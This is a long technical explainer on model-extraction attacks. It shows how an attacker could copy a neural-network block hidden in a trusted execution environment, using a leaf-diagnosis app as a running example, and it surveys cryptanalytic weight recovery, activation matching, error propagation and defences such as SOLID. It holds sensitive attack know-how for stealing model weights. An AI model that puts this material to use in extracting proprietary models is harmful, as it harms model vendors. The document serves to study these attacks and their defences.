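One difficulty is the number of queries needed, because some of a network's behaviour can be confined to a region so small that an attacker is very unlikely to find it. Three ReLU neurons attached to one pixel can form a "tent", a function that is zero except in a narrow range, where it rises to 1 and falls back. Suppose ten pixels each have a tent so narrow that it is above zero for only one of the pixel's 256 values, and the network adds the ten tents, subtracts 9 and applies ReLU. Since no tent is higher than 1, the result is zero unless all ten pixels have those values at once.

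These pixels can take 256¹⁰ combinations of values, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. An attacker who doesn't know the special values and sees only outputs gets a zero for every wrong combination, and each zero rules out only that combination. Trying them all at a million queries a second would take about 38 billion years. In the general form of the theorem, an attacker may need on the order of pᵏ queries for k inputs with p possible values each, even though the network needs only 3k neurons in its widest layer.

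The other result concerns checking a copy when the weights of both networks are known. It relies on the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. With the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 14 and a target of 16, the answer is yes, because 3 + 5 + 8 = 16. A small network can represent this problem with one on/off input for each number. It adds up the numbers that are switched on and passes the sum through a tent-shaped function that is above zero at 16 and zero at every other whole number.

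This network is functionally equivalent to one that always outputs zero exactly when no selection of the numbers adds up to 16. A fast method for comparing any two networks would therefore also solve every subset-sum problem fast. Subset sum is NP-hard, so checking functional equivalence is too. Nobody knows a method that solves an NP-hard problem fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Even if an attacker has a perfect replacement block, the attacker might be unable to prove it, and so might the company, which can read the weights of both blocks.

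Both results rely on networks built for the purpose, so neither shows that ordinary trained networks are hard to copy or compare. Nothing in the proofs suggests that training on leaf photos would produce a hidden region of this kind. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that any efficient method of functionally equivalent extraction must assume that the network being copied is not one of these. The bound on queries also applies only to an attacker limited to inputs and outputs. Jagielski and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered a network's weights from the power use of the chip running it.

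A hidden region also barely affects fidelity. If a copy of the ten-pixel network always outputs zero, it is wrong on about one in 10²⁴ random inputs, so its fidelity on them is practically 100%. A single input on which two networks' outputs disagree is enough to prove that they differ, though proving that they are equivalent may be hard.

### Recovering weights instead of learning from examples

A surrogate that learns from examples depends partly on chance, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Jagielski and colleagues measured this effect for classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, where accuracy was about 90%. They repeatedly trained surrogates on the same labels from the victim. When the starting weights and the order of examples varied, the models agreed on 93.4% of the test pictures. When they fixed both, leaving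 only small irregularities in the GPU's arithmetic, agreement was 93.7%.

They treat about 93.4% as the most that learning can achieve here, even for an attacker who has the victim's training data. That limit is specific to this experiment. Stanton and colleagues' LeNet-5 students, for example, exceeded 99% agreement with their teacher. Still, chance explains why a learned copy tends to fall short of perfect agreement.

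Direct recovery avoids the problem by calculating the weights instead of training them. The output of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet where a neuron switches on or off, and the change in slope there depends on that neuron's weights. Jagielski and colleagues used this to copy networks with one hidden layer (two layers of weights) trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For networks with 12,500 to 50,000 parameters, the copies matched the original's answers on all 10,000 test digits. For a network with 100,000 parameters, the copy differed on two digits, a fidelity of 99.98%. The attack needed roughly 150,000 queries for the smallest network and 1.2 million for the one with 100,000 parameters.

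The method doesn't depend on what the network was trained to do or how well it does it. On CIFAR-10, the copies matched victims with fewer than 200,000 parameters on every test picture, although these victims classified only 29% to 40% of the pictures correctly. The copies therefore reproduced every mistake the victims made on the test set. The same researchers also trained CIFAR-10 surrogates from examples, and those fell far short of that.

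Agreement on 10,000 test pictures doesn't establish functional equivalence, because the networks may differ on other inputs. Carlini and colleagues came closer by copying a network of about 100,000 parameters so that the copy's output stayed within 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003, of the original's for every input with pixel values between 0 and 1. The NP-hardness result rules out a fast method that works for every pair of networks, but not such a guarantee for a particular pair.

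Direct recovery required much more access than passive collection provides. The attacker could choose any input, saw the raw output scores to 64-bit precision, and knew the architecture. The hidden layer also had to be narrower than the input. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that returning only labels would have stopped their attack.

Later work has relaxed several of these conditions, though mostly for small networks. In 2024, Foerster and colleagues recovered a trained network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes. *Navigating the Deep* extended recovery to eight hidden layers of eight neurons, with very small errors on about three quarters of the region searched. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) used only labels to copy networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the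 copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of random inputs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recovered the architecture along with the weights, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did the same for convolutional networks. But *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) reached only 56% and 58% agreement on two CIFAR-10 networks, even though its method used internal information that an outside attacker would not have.

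Two studies from August 2026 are closer to the leaf app because, in each, the attacker targets a single block and can choose its input vectors. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) recovered most of the first-layer weight directions of such blocks in small image classifiers and fitted the remaining weights. With the replacement in place, each classifier gave its original answer on more than 92% of pictures. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) copied blocks from the open language models Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The copies had a median output error below 1% when the original block ran at high precision, and between 0.3% and 4.6% in four tests at lower precision. None of the lower-precision copies reproduced every stored weight.

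Shi and Fu stress that nobody has worked out how to obtain a block's responses from the outputs of a complete language model. Partitioning the model can expose those responses, because they cross the TEE boundary. The owner would still have to inject activations, and the design would have to leave them unmasked. An attacker limited to passive collection has to train a replacement on the activations that ordinary use produces.

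## How an error inside the block reaches the model's answer

When an attacker trains a replacement on recorded activations, r(h) will usually be close to b(h) on most photos but not equal to it. The layers after the block turn this difference into a change in the scores, and they may magnify it or almost erase it. A small activation error therefore does not by itself guarantee fidelity or task accuracy.

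### Sensitivity and the gap between the top two scores

Write d = r(h) − b(h) for the error on one photo. The later layers t then receive z + d instead of z, and to first order the ten scores change by

t(z + d) − t(z) ≈ J d

J is a table with ten rows, one per label, and 128 columns, one per entry of z. Each number in it is the change in one label's score per unit change in one entry of z. J differs from photo to photo. If the only non-linear steps in t are ReLUs, the formula is exact as long as the error doesn't switch any neuron in t on or off.

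Suppose the app gives a photo 4.2 for mildew and 3.7 for rust, with the other labels far behind. The label changes only if an error raises rust's score relative to mildew's by more than 0.5. One replacement block outputs a value 0.1 too high in entry 17, where the later layers multiply errors by ten. Rust gains 1.0 on mildew, and the surrogate's answer changes to "rust". Another block is 0.1 too high in entry 90, where the later layers divide errors by ten, so rust gains only 0.01 and the answer stays "mildew". Each error adds 0.01 to the squared error, so training on activations penalizes them equally.

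The sign matters too. If entry 17 were 0.1 too low, mildew's lead would grow to 1.5.

Many errors are harmless because J has only ten rows, so at least 118 of the 128 independent directions in which z can be wrong have no first-order effect on any score. But those directions vary between photos, and a large error can affect the scores in ways the first-order formula misses.

If the leaf in the example really has rust, the first replacement has lost fidelity but corrected the app.

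### What an average error can promise

An activation error of 0.01 over 1,000 photos could mean an error of size 0.1 on every photo, or of size 1 on ten photos and none on the others. If every photo has an error of 0.1, fidelity could still be 100%, provided all the errors point in harmless directions. But if they all point in the direction that amplifies them ten times against the leading label, the surrogate gives a different answer on every photo where that label leads by less than 1. If only ten photos have errors, fidelity is at least 99%, because the other 990 answers stay the same.

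A guarantee therefore needs the gaps and the sensitivities as well. Let m be the gap on a photo, and K the largest factor by which t can turn an error into a change in the difference between two scores. The label can change only if the error is at least m/K in size. For any threshold τ, then,

1 − F ≤ Pr[ m ≤ Kτ ] + (activation error) / τ²

The first term is the share of photos with small gaps. The second limits the share that can have an error of size τ or more, since many large errors would raise the average. With K = 10, an activation error of 0.0001 and τ = 0.05, the second term is 4%. If 3% of photos have a gap of 0.5 or less, fidelity is at least 93%. With an activation error of 0.01, the second term would be 400% and the bound would be uninformative.

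The phone's owner can estimate all of this on new photos, because t is stored in ordinary memory. But for a deep t, a K that covers every case may be far larger than the amplification of a typical error, so the bound is often very pessimistic.

### Several replaced blocks in a row

Where a design hides several blocks, every replacement after the first receives slightly wrong inputs. If the first replacement is wrong by d₁, the second is wrong by about

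J₂ d₁ + d₂

where J₂ is the second replacement's sensitivity and d₂ its own error on the correct input. The next block inherits this sum and adds to it. If every block makes an error of size δ and multiplies incoming errors by K, the worst case after n blocks is δ(1 + K + … + Kⁿ⁻¹). For five blocks and δ = 0.1, that comes to 0.19 with K = 0.5, to 0.5 with K = 1 and to 3.1 with K = 2. Errors in unrelated directions partly cancel, so with K = 1 a total of about 0.22 is more typical.

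Training fits the second replacement to correct inputs but doesn't directly constrain its outputs on slightly wrong ones, so J₂ may be larger than the original block's sensitivity.

In *Puzzle*, Nvidia's researchers replaced many blocks of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to make a faster model with 51 billion parameters. They warn that errors may compound because later blocks, trained separately, never adapt to the errors of earlier ones. After the separate training, the new model scored 78.39 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against the original's 81.66. End-to-end training then raised the score to 80.20 and cut the KL divergence between the two models' next-word predictions from 0.19 to 0.08.

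The accumulation of errors can't explain all of the lost performance, since many of the new blocks were deliberately smaller than the old ones and could not have matched them exactly. Still, the model kept most of its original performance with many blocks replaced at once, which is encouraging for an attacker who has to replace only one.

The researchers also measured how an error in a single block affects the whole model. They put one new block into the otherwise intact original, recorded how far the model's predictions moved, and used the sum of these scores to choose a combination of blocks. They compared it with an equally fast random combination from the same library. After both models had trained on a further 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the chosen one scored 84.30 on a combined scale of exam and conversation results, and the random one scored 74.01.

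### Training on activations or on answers

The leaf app's owner could also train the replacement through the final answer. The app displays only a label, but the owner has t and the recorded z and can compute all ten of the original scores, t(z). Training would then minimise the average of

‖t(r(h)) − t(z)‖² ≈ ‖J d‖²

To first order, this is still activation matching, with each error weighted according to its effect on the scores. The error in entry 17 counts about 10,000 times as much as the one in entry 90. However, each photo supplies ten target numbers instead of 128, so the same recordings constrain the replacement less.

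Experiments on model stitching compare the two kinds of training. Researchers join the first layers of one trained network to the last layers of another through a small map, usually linear, and train only the map. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) stitched pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture but different random starting weights. They fitted one map to the second network's activations by least squares, and trained another through the second network's later layers to reproduce that network's answers.

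On ResNet-20, the map trained on answers preserved nearly all of the second network's accuracy at most layers, and 80% at the worst layer. The map fitted to activations did well at some layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others. When Csiszárik and colleagues continued training a least-squares map on answers, the answers improved but the fit to the activations got worse.

They also restricted the maps to 4, 8 or 16 directions. Training on answers again worked better. This suggests that the directions in which activations vary most, which squared error favours, aren't necessarily the ones that matter to the later layers. A linear map can't reproduce another network's activations exactly, so these experiments compare the methods when some error is unavoidable. A replacement with the same architecture as b could in principle bring the error to zero, and then the choice of method would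 make no difference.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, also trained the map using the network's final answer, but with correct labels as the target. Their "stitching penalty" is the stitched network's error rate minus that of the network that supplied the last layers. For separately trained networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points, wherever the networks were joined. Joining a trained network to a random one gave a high penalty, so the map was not simply learning the task by itself.

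A large difference in activations may not matter. If someone appends 1,000 random numbers to a layer's output, the measured distance from the original will be large, but a stitching map can discard the extra numbers without losing any of the original output.

A low stitching penalty shows that the network loses little accuracy, which is a weaker result than fidelity. In one experiment by Bansal and colleagues, replacing the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 pictures with layers trained on 25,000 improved its accuracy, so the replacement must have changed some of its answers.

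In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) tested whether maps trained on answers produce natural activations. For each layer, they trained a detector to recognise the activations that natural pictures produce there. The detectors could almost always distinguish the maps' output from natural activations, even though the stitched networks were usually very accurate. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and started training from a map that changed nothing. Maps fitted to activations gave natural-looking output whenever they worked well.

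A replacement trained only on answers may therefore produce vectors that the shielded block never would and send them to t. A user of the surrogate wouldn't notice, but the replacement might stop working if someone retrained t, because its errors are harmless only with the version of t it was trained with.

*Puzzle* compares different training targets on a language model. Each run started from the 51-billion-parameter model with its separately trained blocks and continued training for about 5 billion tokens. The score combines exam and conversation results, and the divergence measures how far a model's predictions are from the original model's.

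| Target of the further training | Score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.55 | 0.19 |
| Actual next words in the text | 77.83 | 0.31 |
| Original's activations | 83.40 | 0.16 |
| Original's predictions | 83.07 | 0.10 |
| Original's activations and predictions | 84.16 | 0.11 |

The original model scores 85.48. Training on its predictions produced a closer imitation than training on its activations, but a slightly lower score. Training on both gave the best score and nearly the closest imitation. An attacker who has the boundary activations can also train on both.

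### Hiding early layers or late ones

An error in an early block passes through more layers before it reaches the answer. In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes early layers better to hide, using five language models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. Their defence, SOLID, is meant for vendors' models that customers such as hospitals want to run on their own machines and adapt to private data. It hides a few of the first layers and leaves the rest open for adaptation.

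The attacker in the tests knows the architecture of the hidden layers and the weights of all the other layers, and sees both the model's final output and the vectors that leave the hidden part. The attacker also chooses the queries, which passive collection doesn't allow. The attack replaces the hidden layers with randomly initialised ones and trains on 51,000 examples, half exam questions and half general instructions. One version trains the whole surrogate on the victim's final output. The other two train only the replacement layers, one on that output and the other on the recorded vectors.

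Huang and colleagues divide the surrogate's score on each of 16 benchmarks by the victim's and average the ratios. With the first version of the attack, the averages were:

| Victim model | First one or two layers hidden | Last layer hidden | Whole model hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 21.9% | 77.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 25.3% | 86.5% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5% | 73.7% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 23.9% | 88.9% | 22.4% |

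The last column is the fully shielded baseline. Ratios of 22% to 26% are roughly what guessing achieves, because many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. The copy of the fully shielded 70B model got 63% of the original's score on PIQA, which has two options per question, and almost nothing in mathematics and programming.

So hiding two of the 70B model's 80 layers protected it about as well as hiding all of them, provided they were the first two. The number of layers the attacker can read doesn't explain this, since hiding the last layer leaves almost the same number readable. More data didn't help the attacker much either. With 500,000 examples, the ratio for Llama2-7B rose from 25.3% to 25.8% when the first layer was hidden, and from 86.5% to 96.9% when the last was.

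Training the replacement on recorded vectors worked about as well in these tests as training it on the model's final output. For the 70B model with its last layer hidden, training only the replacement gave 77.4% with the recorded vectors as the target and 78.1% with the final output. With the first two layers hidden, the surrogate did no better than chance under either method. These scores alone can't show whether the replacement fitted the recorded vectors badly or whether the later layers magnified a modest error.

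### The argument for a transition layer

When Huang and colleagues hid one layer of Llama2-7B at a time, the ratio stayed near 20% for layers before the 14th and was higher after that. They call such a point the transition layer. In Mistral-7B it came at the 24th of 32 layers, but in Phi-2 and Phi-1.5 only hiding the first pair of layers gave strong protection. In the much smaller OPT-350M, however, hiding the middle layers gave the most protection.

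They choose how many layers to hide by filling the hidden positions with random weights and measuring the whole model's loss, which avoids running an attack each time. This loss predicted the attacker's success well on Llama2-7B, with correlations as strong as −0.98, but poorly on OPT-350M. Random layers make huge errors, so the test measures how well a model tolerates severe damage, whereas a trained replacement may affect the model more subtly.

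They also give a mathematical argument for a simplified transformer with infinitely many layers, where each layer only adds to each word's vector a weighted average of all the words' vectors. The vectors can be split into a part that all words share and the differences between words. By their calculation, each layer doubles the shared part but multiplies the differences by at most 1 + β, for some β below 1. With β = 0.5, the differences lose at least a quarter of their size relative to the shared part at every layer, and after 20 layers at most 0.3% is left. If an imperfect replacement early in the network introduces a shared part, the remaining layers shrink the differences relative to it until every word has the same vector. The theorem sets the cutoff for "early" at a fraction log₂(2/(1 + β)) of the network's depth, or about 42% for β = 0.5. Beyond that point, some networks can avoid the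 collapse on some inputs, whatever weights the replacement has.

But the shared part also outgrows the differences in an undamaged network of this kind. The victim would lose the distinctions between words on almost every input, except where the shared part is exactly zero. Real transformers have finitely many layers and other components between the attention steps, and they don't collapse like this. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a transition in real models, and the case for one rests on the experiments. *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-box Extractions*, a 2024 paper with the same kind of theorem, also reports that hiding one early layer of Llama2-7B protects it about as well as hiding all 32.

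### What "functionally equivalent" rests on

In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Huang and colleagues write that attacks on a hidden last layer can produce a "functionally equivalent replica" of the victim model. They base this on benchmark scores, which measure each model's answers against the correct ones rather than against the other model's, so the scores can't show functional equivalence in the strict sense.

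A surrogate matches its victim's performance much better on some tasks than on others. With the last layer of the 70B model hidden, the surrogate reached 98% to 99% of the victim's score on common-sense questions, but only 59% on programming and 40% on NaturalQuestions, a test of factual knowledge. The surrogate of Llama2-7B reached 110% of its victim's score on MMLU, so it must have answered some questions differently.

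## What natural activations leave undetermined

A replacement block that closely fits 5,000 recorded activations may still have a large error on the next vector it receives, depending on where that vector lies. Natural activations fill only part of the space of vectors that could enter the block. The training loss adds up errors on the recorded activations alone, so two replacements that agree on those have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. The trained replacement's behavior elsewhere must therefore come from its architecture, its starting weights and the training method.

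This matters much less for task accuracy and for fidelity in ordinary use than for functional equivalence. The phone's owner can check the fit on natural inputs by setting aside some recordings for testing, but a passive owner has no recordings from the rest of the space.

A replacement may still be correct where natural activations leave its output undetermined. One with b's architecture, for example, may well continue the pattern as b does. But *Neural Network Approximation* (2020), a survey of what such networks can represent and learn, points out that observations of a function guarantee how well it can be predicted at new points only when combined with a further assumption about the function.

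### The linear case

For a single linear layer, it is possible to work out exactly what training leaves undetermined. Take one output of the layer, with no ReLU. It is a weighted sum w·h, where w holds the layer's secret weights. (A bias fits the same scheme if every h gets an extra entry equal to 1.) The replacement has weights u, which start at w₀, and training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (u·hᵢ − w·hᵢ)²

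Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts from u a small multiple of the gradient,

(2/n) Σᵢ [(u − w)·hᵢ] hᵢ

Each square bracket is a single number, the replacement's error on photo i. The gradient is therefore a sum of multiples of the recorded activations, and so is every change that training makes to u.

The set of all such sums is the span of the record. Let P be the projection that keeps the part of a vector inside the span and removes the part perpendicular to it, and let I − P keep only the perpendicular part. Since every step lies inside the span, (I − P)u never moves from its starting value, (I − P)w₀. Inside the span, the loss is a bowl with one lowest point. It reaches zero when u − w is perpendicular to every recorded activation, which means Pu = Pw, and small enough steps lead there. Training therefore ends at

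u = Pw + (I − P)w₀

and the error that remains is (I − P)(w₀ − w). The same holds for every output. With the weights of all outputs side by side as the columns of a table W, training ends at PW + (I − P)W₀, with a remaining error of (I − P)(W₀ − W).

Suppose a layer has weights (3, 2) and the two entries of its input h are equal in every recording. A replacement trained from starting weights (0, 0) ends at (2.5, 2.5), and one trained from (4, 0) ends at (4.5, 0.5). Both match the original perfectly on the recordings, since all three give 5 for the input (1, 1). For the input (1, −1), the original gives 1 and the replacements give 0 and 4.

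The gradient calculation is standard, and *GradOrth* (2023) uses it to detect unfamiliar inputs. In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, Advani and Saxe (2017) use the term "frozen subspace" for the directions that training never changes. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves that training on one example at a time also reaches the weights closest to the starting ones among all those that fit the data perfectly.

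Other training methods fill in the missing part differently. The optimiser Adam scales each weight's step separately, so it turns a gradient proportional to (1, 2) into a first step proportional to (1, 1), which lies outside the span. *Minnorm training* (2018) presents a method that shrinks the frozen part to zero, and in its tests the final error no longer depended on the size of the starting weights. Zero is often a better guess than a large random number, but it still leaves an error of −(I − P)w.

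The leaf app's block has a ReLU between its two layers, so the formula for the end point no longer applies. But the gradient for each neuron in the first layer is still a sum of multiples of the recorded activations, whatever comes after that layer. If the 5,000 photos spanned only 40 of the 128 directions, plain gradient descent would leave the weights of each of the 128 neurons unchanged along the other 88, which account for 11,264 of the layer's 16,384 degrees of freedom. *Neural Network Approximation* reports that the rest of the linear analysis is also approximately valid for very wide networks.

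### Starting from a public model

The remaining error (I − P)(W₀ − W) is small if the starting weights are close to the secret ones. An attacker can often find such starting weights, because many vendors fine-tune a public pretrained model instead of training from scratch. Zhou and colleagues assume that the device's owner can identify the public model with standard fingerprinting techniques. Their attack on disguised weights relies on the secret weights still resembling the public ones.

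In the linear case, starting from the public weights can remove the error entirely. Fine-tuning is also gradient descent, so it changes a layer's weights only within the span of the activations that the vendor's data produced. Suppose the public layer has weights (2, 1), and the vendor fine-tunes it to (3, 2) on data where both entries of h are equal. The change, (1, 1), lies in that span. An attacker who records similar data and starts from (2, 1) also ends at (3, 2). These weights are correct even for inputs like (1, −1), which neither of them used, because the vendor changed nothing in the directions missing from the record.

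Real vendors don't satisfy these conditions exactly. They may fine-tune the earlier layers as well, which changes the activations, or use Adam, whose steps leave the span. If a vendor trained from scratch on private data, the attacker doesn't have this starting point.

Training can also damage a good starting point. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied networks with a pretrained first part and a new, random last layer. For example, suppose the block computes 2h₁ + 2h₂, the replacement computes v(B₁h₁ + B₂h₂), and h₂ is zero throughout the record. The public weights B₁ = B₂ = 1 are ideal, and v starts at 0.5. If only v is trained, it rises to 2 and the replacement matches the block on every input. If all three weights are trained, v and B₁ rise but B₂ stays at 1, and the replacement ends at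 about 2h₁ + 1.29h₂. Both replacements fit the record perfectly, but the second gives h₂ the wrong weight.

Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers on ten tests with changed inputs. On familiar data, training the whole network gave higher average accuracy than training only the last layer (85% against 83%), but on the changed inputs it gave lower accuracy (59% against 66%). These results show that training can undo a good starting point, but they don't show how much fidelity an attacker would lose as a result, because the study measured accuracy rather than agreement with another network.

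### Directions that hardly vary

In practice, an activation rarely stays at exactly zero in any direction. Suppose that in one direction the recorded activations average zero and have a variance of 0.0001, so that a typical component is about 0.01. If the replacement's weight in that direction is wrong by 1, it adds

1² × 0.0001 = 0.0001

to the average squared error. On an unfamiliar input with a component of 1 in the same direction, the squared error is 1, or 10,000 times as much. An owner who checks the replacement on more garden photos would see only the 0.0001.

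Training also corrects such a weight very slowly. For a linear layer, Advani and Saxe show that the error in each direction shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is training time in suitable units and λ is proportional to the variance in that direction. By the time the error in a direction of variance 1 has fallen to 0.7% of its starting value, 99.95% of the error remains in a direction of variance 0.0001. The replacement keeps nearly all of its starting weight in that direction, almost as if the record did not contain it. Training 10,000 times as long would reduce this error to 0.7% too, but it would hardly improve the loss on natural activations, so an attacker who cares only about the product has little reason to continue.

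### ReLU units that never switch

Even when the record spans every direction, it can miss some of the behaviour of a block with ReLUs. Suppose one neuron in the shielded block computes ReLU(h₅ − 4), the next layer multiplies the result by 10, and h₅ never exceeds 3 in any leaf photo. The neuron then outputs zero throughout the record. If a street sign produces h₅ = 6, the neuron adds 20 to an entry of z, and the replacement could not have learned to do the same from the record.

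Neurons that are always on cause a similar problem. If h₇ never exceeds 5 in the recorded activations, a neuron that computes ReLU(6 − h₇) gives the same output as the linear function 6 − h₇. A replacement that has learned the linear function fits those activations perfectly, but at h₇ = 8 it gives −2 where the original gives 0. The recorded activations can also leave the replacement's own neurons undetermined, because a ReLU neuron that is off for all of them has a gradient of zero and keeps its starting weights.

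Large language models contain many neurons that ordinary text rarely or never switches on. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examined Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU, on more than 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles, code, court opinions, medical abstracts and mathematics problems. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of the neurons never switched on. Almost all of these neurons were in the first half of the network.

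Voita and colleagues couldn't tell whether the neurons that stayed silent on their text can never activate or respond to patterns too rare to appear in it. This matters because a replacement can leave out a neuron only if no input activates it. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) reports both kinds of behaviour during training. Some neurons that were silent for a whole batch of text became active again later, but neurons still unused after an early stage had effectively dropped out of the model.

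Other neurons in OPT switch on almost only for a few tokens. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 such neurons, including one for "weather" and its variants. If nobody types that word while an attacker is recording, the neuron stays off, and the record contains no information about what it does.

Many newer models use smooth functions in place of ReLU, so their neurons don't switch off completely, but some can still contribute almost nothing. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) reports such neurons in open models trained with Muon, a widely used optimiser, again mostly in the early layers.

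### When the mix of inputs changes

Unfamiliar inputs can be less strange than street signs. Suppose 1% of the photos in ordinary use show leaves under greenhouse lamps, and a nursery adopts the replacement and takes half of its photos under such lamps. Greenhouse photos are then 50 times as common as they were in the record. This ratio limits how much worse the replacement can get.

Let p(x) be the density of inputs in ordinary use, q(x) their density in the new setting, and s(x) the replacement's squared error on input x. If q(x)/p(x) is never more than B, then

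∫ s(x) q(x) dx = ∫ s(x) [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) dx ≤ B ∫ s(x) p(x) dx

so the average squared error grows by a factor of B at most. In the nursery, an activation error of 0.0001 can rise to no more than 0.005. The same argument works for label disagreements, which gives

1 − F_new ≤ B (1 − F_old)

The surrogate's 99% fidelity in ordinary use guarantees only 50% fidelity in the nursery, because the 1% of photos on which the models disagree could be exactly the greenhouse photos.

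Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, define the density ratio this way and study how it affects learning from noisy examples. In their error bound for a standard regression method, the part due to noise grows in proportion to B/n, so with B = 50, the owner's 5,000 recordings are worth roughly as much as 100 recordings from the nursery. Ma and colleagues also study cases in which the ratio has no upper limit but the average of its square is finite. Their method for those cases gives more weight to examples that are more common in the new setting and caps the weights.

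If the new setting includes inputs that never occur in ordinary use, p(x) is zero for them and the bound gives no guarantee. The bound is also nearly useless for directions that hardly vary. In a bell-shaped distribution with variance 0.0001, a component of 1 is 100 standard deviations from the mean, so B is enormous if the new setting makes such a component common. The bound is therefore informative for a nursery with more greenhouse photos, but not for random noise.

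### How many directions real activations use

Much of the evidence on this comes from work on model compression. *DRONE* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of two quite different 5×5 weight matrices that produce the same output for every input in a certain plane. Outside that plane, their outputs can differ greatly. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the first output is 7 with one matrix and −54.5 with the other.

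Their compression method relies on the activations of the language model BERT lying close to such a low-dimensional subspace. BERT's weights lack this structure. The singular values of a weight matrix measure how strongly it acts along different directions, and in BERT the larger half make up only about 60% of their sum. If a few directions dominated, that share would be close to 100%.

Yu and Wu (2023), in *Compressing Transformers*, found the same contrast in image classifiers. They compressed Swin-B by keeping half of the directions in each layer. Before any retraining, accuracy fell from 83.47% to 78.16% when they kept the directions that mattered most for the layer's outputs on real pictures, and to 74.30% when they kept the directions that were strongest in the weights. With a more flexible version of the method, 2,000 pictures worked almost as well as all 1.28 million (81.15% against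 81.22%), so a small natural sample is enough to find the directions that natural inputs use most. *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) and *Lillama* (2024) report that activations are also lower-dimensional than weights in more recent language models.

But these results don't show that whole directions are missing from the record. Keeping 90% of the variation, for example, doesn't determine how the other 10% is spread. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports low stable rank for the queries, keys and values in the attention layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For activations that average zero, stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance in the strongest direction. If one direction has variance 1 and 127 others have variance 0.01, the stable rank is 2.27,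 yet the activations span all 128 directions.

How many directions the activations cover also depends on where they are measured. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) analysed 10 million activation vectors from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The effective rank, another measure of how many directions are in use, was about 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs and about 90% for the residual stream, the vector that one transformer layer passes to the next. A shielded block made of whole transformer layers receives the residual stream as input, so the record probably covers most directions of that input reasonably well.

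In *All Rivers Run to the Sea*, Niu, Ali and colleagues (2024) also divide a network between a TEE and an ordinary GPU, though to protect users' data rather than the model. They could closely approximate the activations after ResNet-18's first convolution with a small share of the channels. However, they analysed each picture separately. Different pictures may use different directions, so a record of 5,000 pictures need not be low-dimensional even if each picture is.

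In a related experiment, training found two substantially different maps that gave similar predictions on natural activations. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) trained linear maps that let GPT-2 Small's final layer read predictions from earlier layers. A map restricted to changes in 64 directions did almost as well as an unrestricted one, with a KL divergence at the final layer within 7% of the unrestricted map's. But cutting the unrestricted map's changes down to their 64 strongest directions raised the divergence by 54%, so the restricted map was not a compressed version of it.

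### When the record determines more

Recorded activations determine a linear layer completely if they span every direction and carry no noise. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) gives the standard result that the least-squares solution is then unique. For a layer with 128 inputs and a bias, 129 suitably independent recordings are enough, and the replacement is exact on street signs and random noise as well. So a vendor who shields a single linear layer but exposes its input and output vectors can't rely on natural data being too narrow to reveal the layer.

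A little noise has little effect on this. Suppose the TEE rounds its outputs to steps of 0.01, and the owner computes the least-squares solution instead of waiting for gradient descent. With 5,000 recordings, the typical weight error is about 0.004 in a direction with variance 0.0001. It reaches about 0.4 only when the variance falls to 0.00000001.

Recorded activations that span every direction determine a linear layer, but they can leave a block with ReLUs undetermined. Suppose the record contains only vectors (h₁, h₂) with h₂ = h₁². These vectors span the whole plane, although they lie on a one-dimensional curve. Adding 5(h₂ − h₁²) to the block's output changes nothing on the curve and a great deal elsewhere, and a ReLU network can approximate this term arbitrarily closely. Jagielski and colleagues describe natural inputs as concentrated near a low-dimensional surface. If that surface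 is curved, their description is compatible with the high effective rank of the residual stream.

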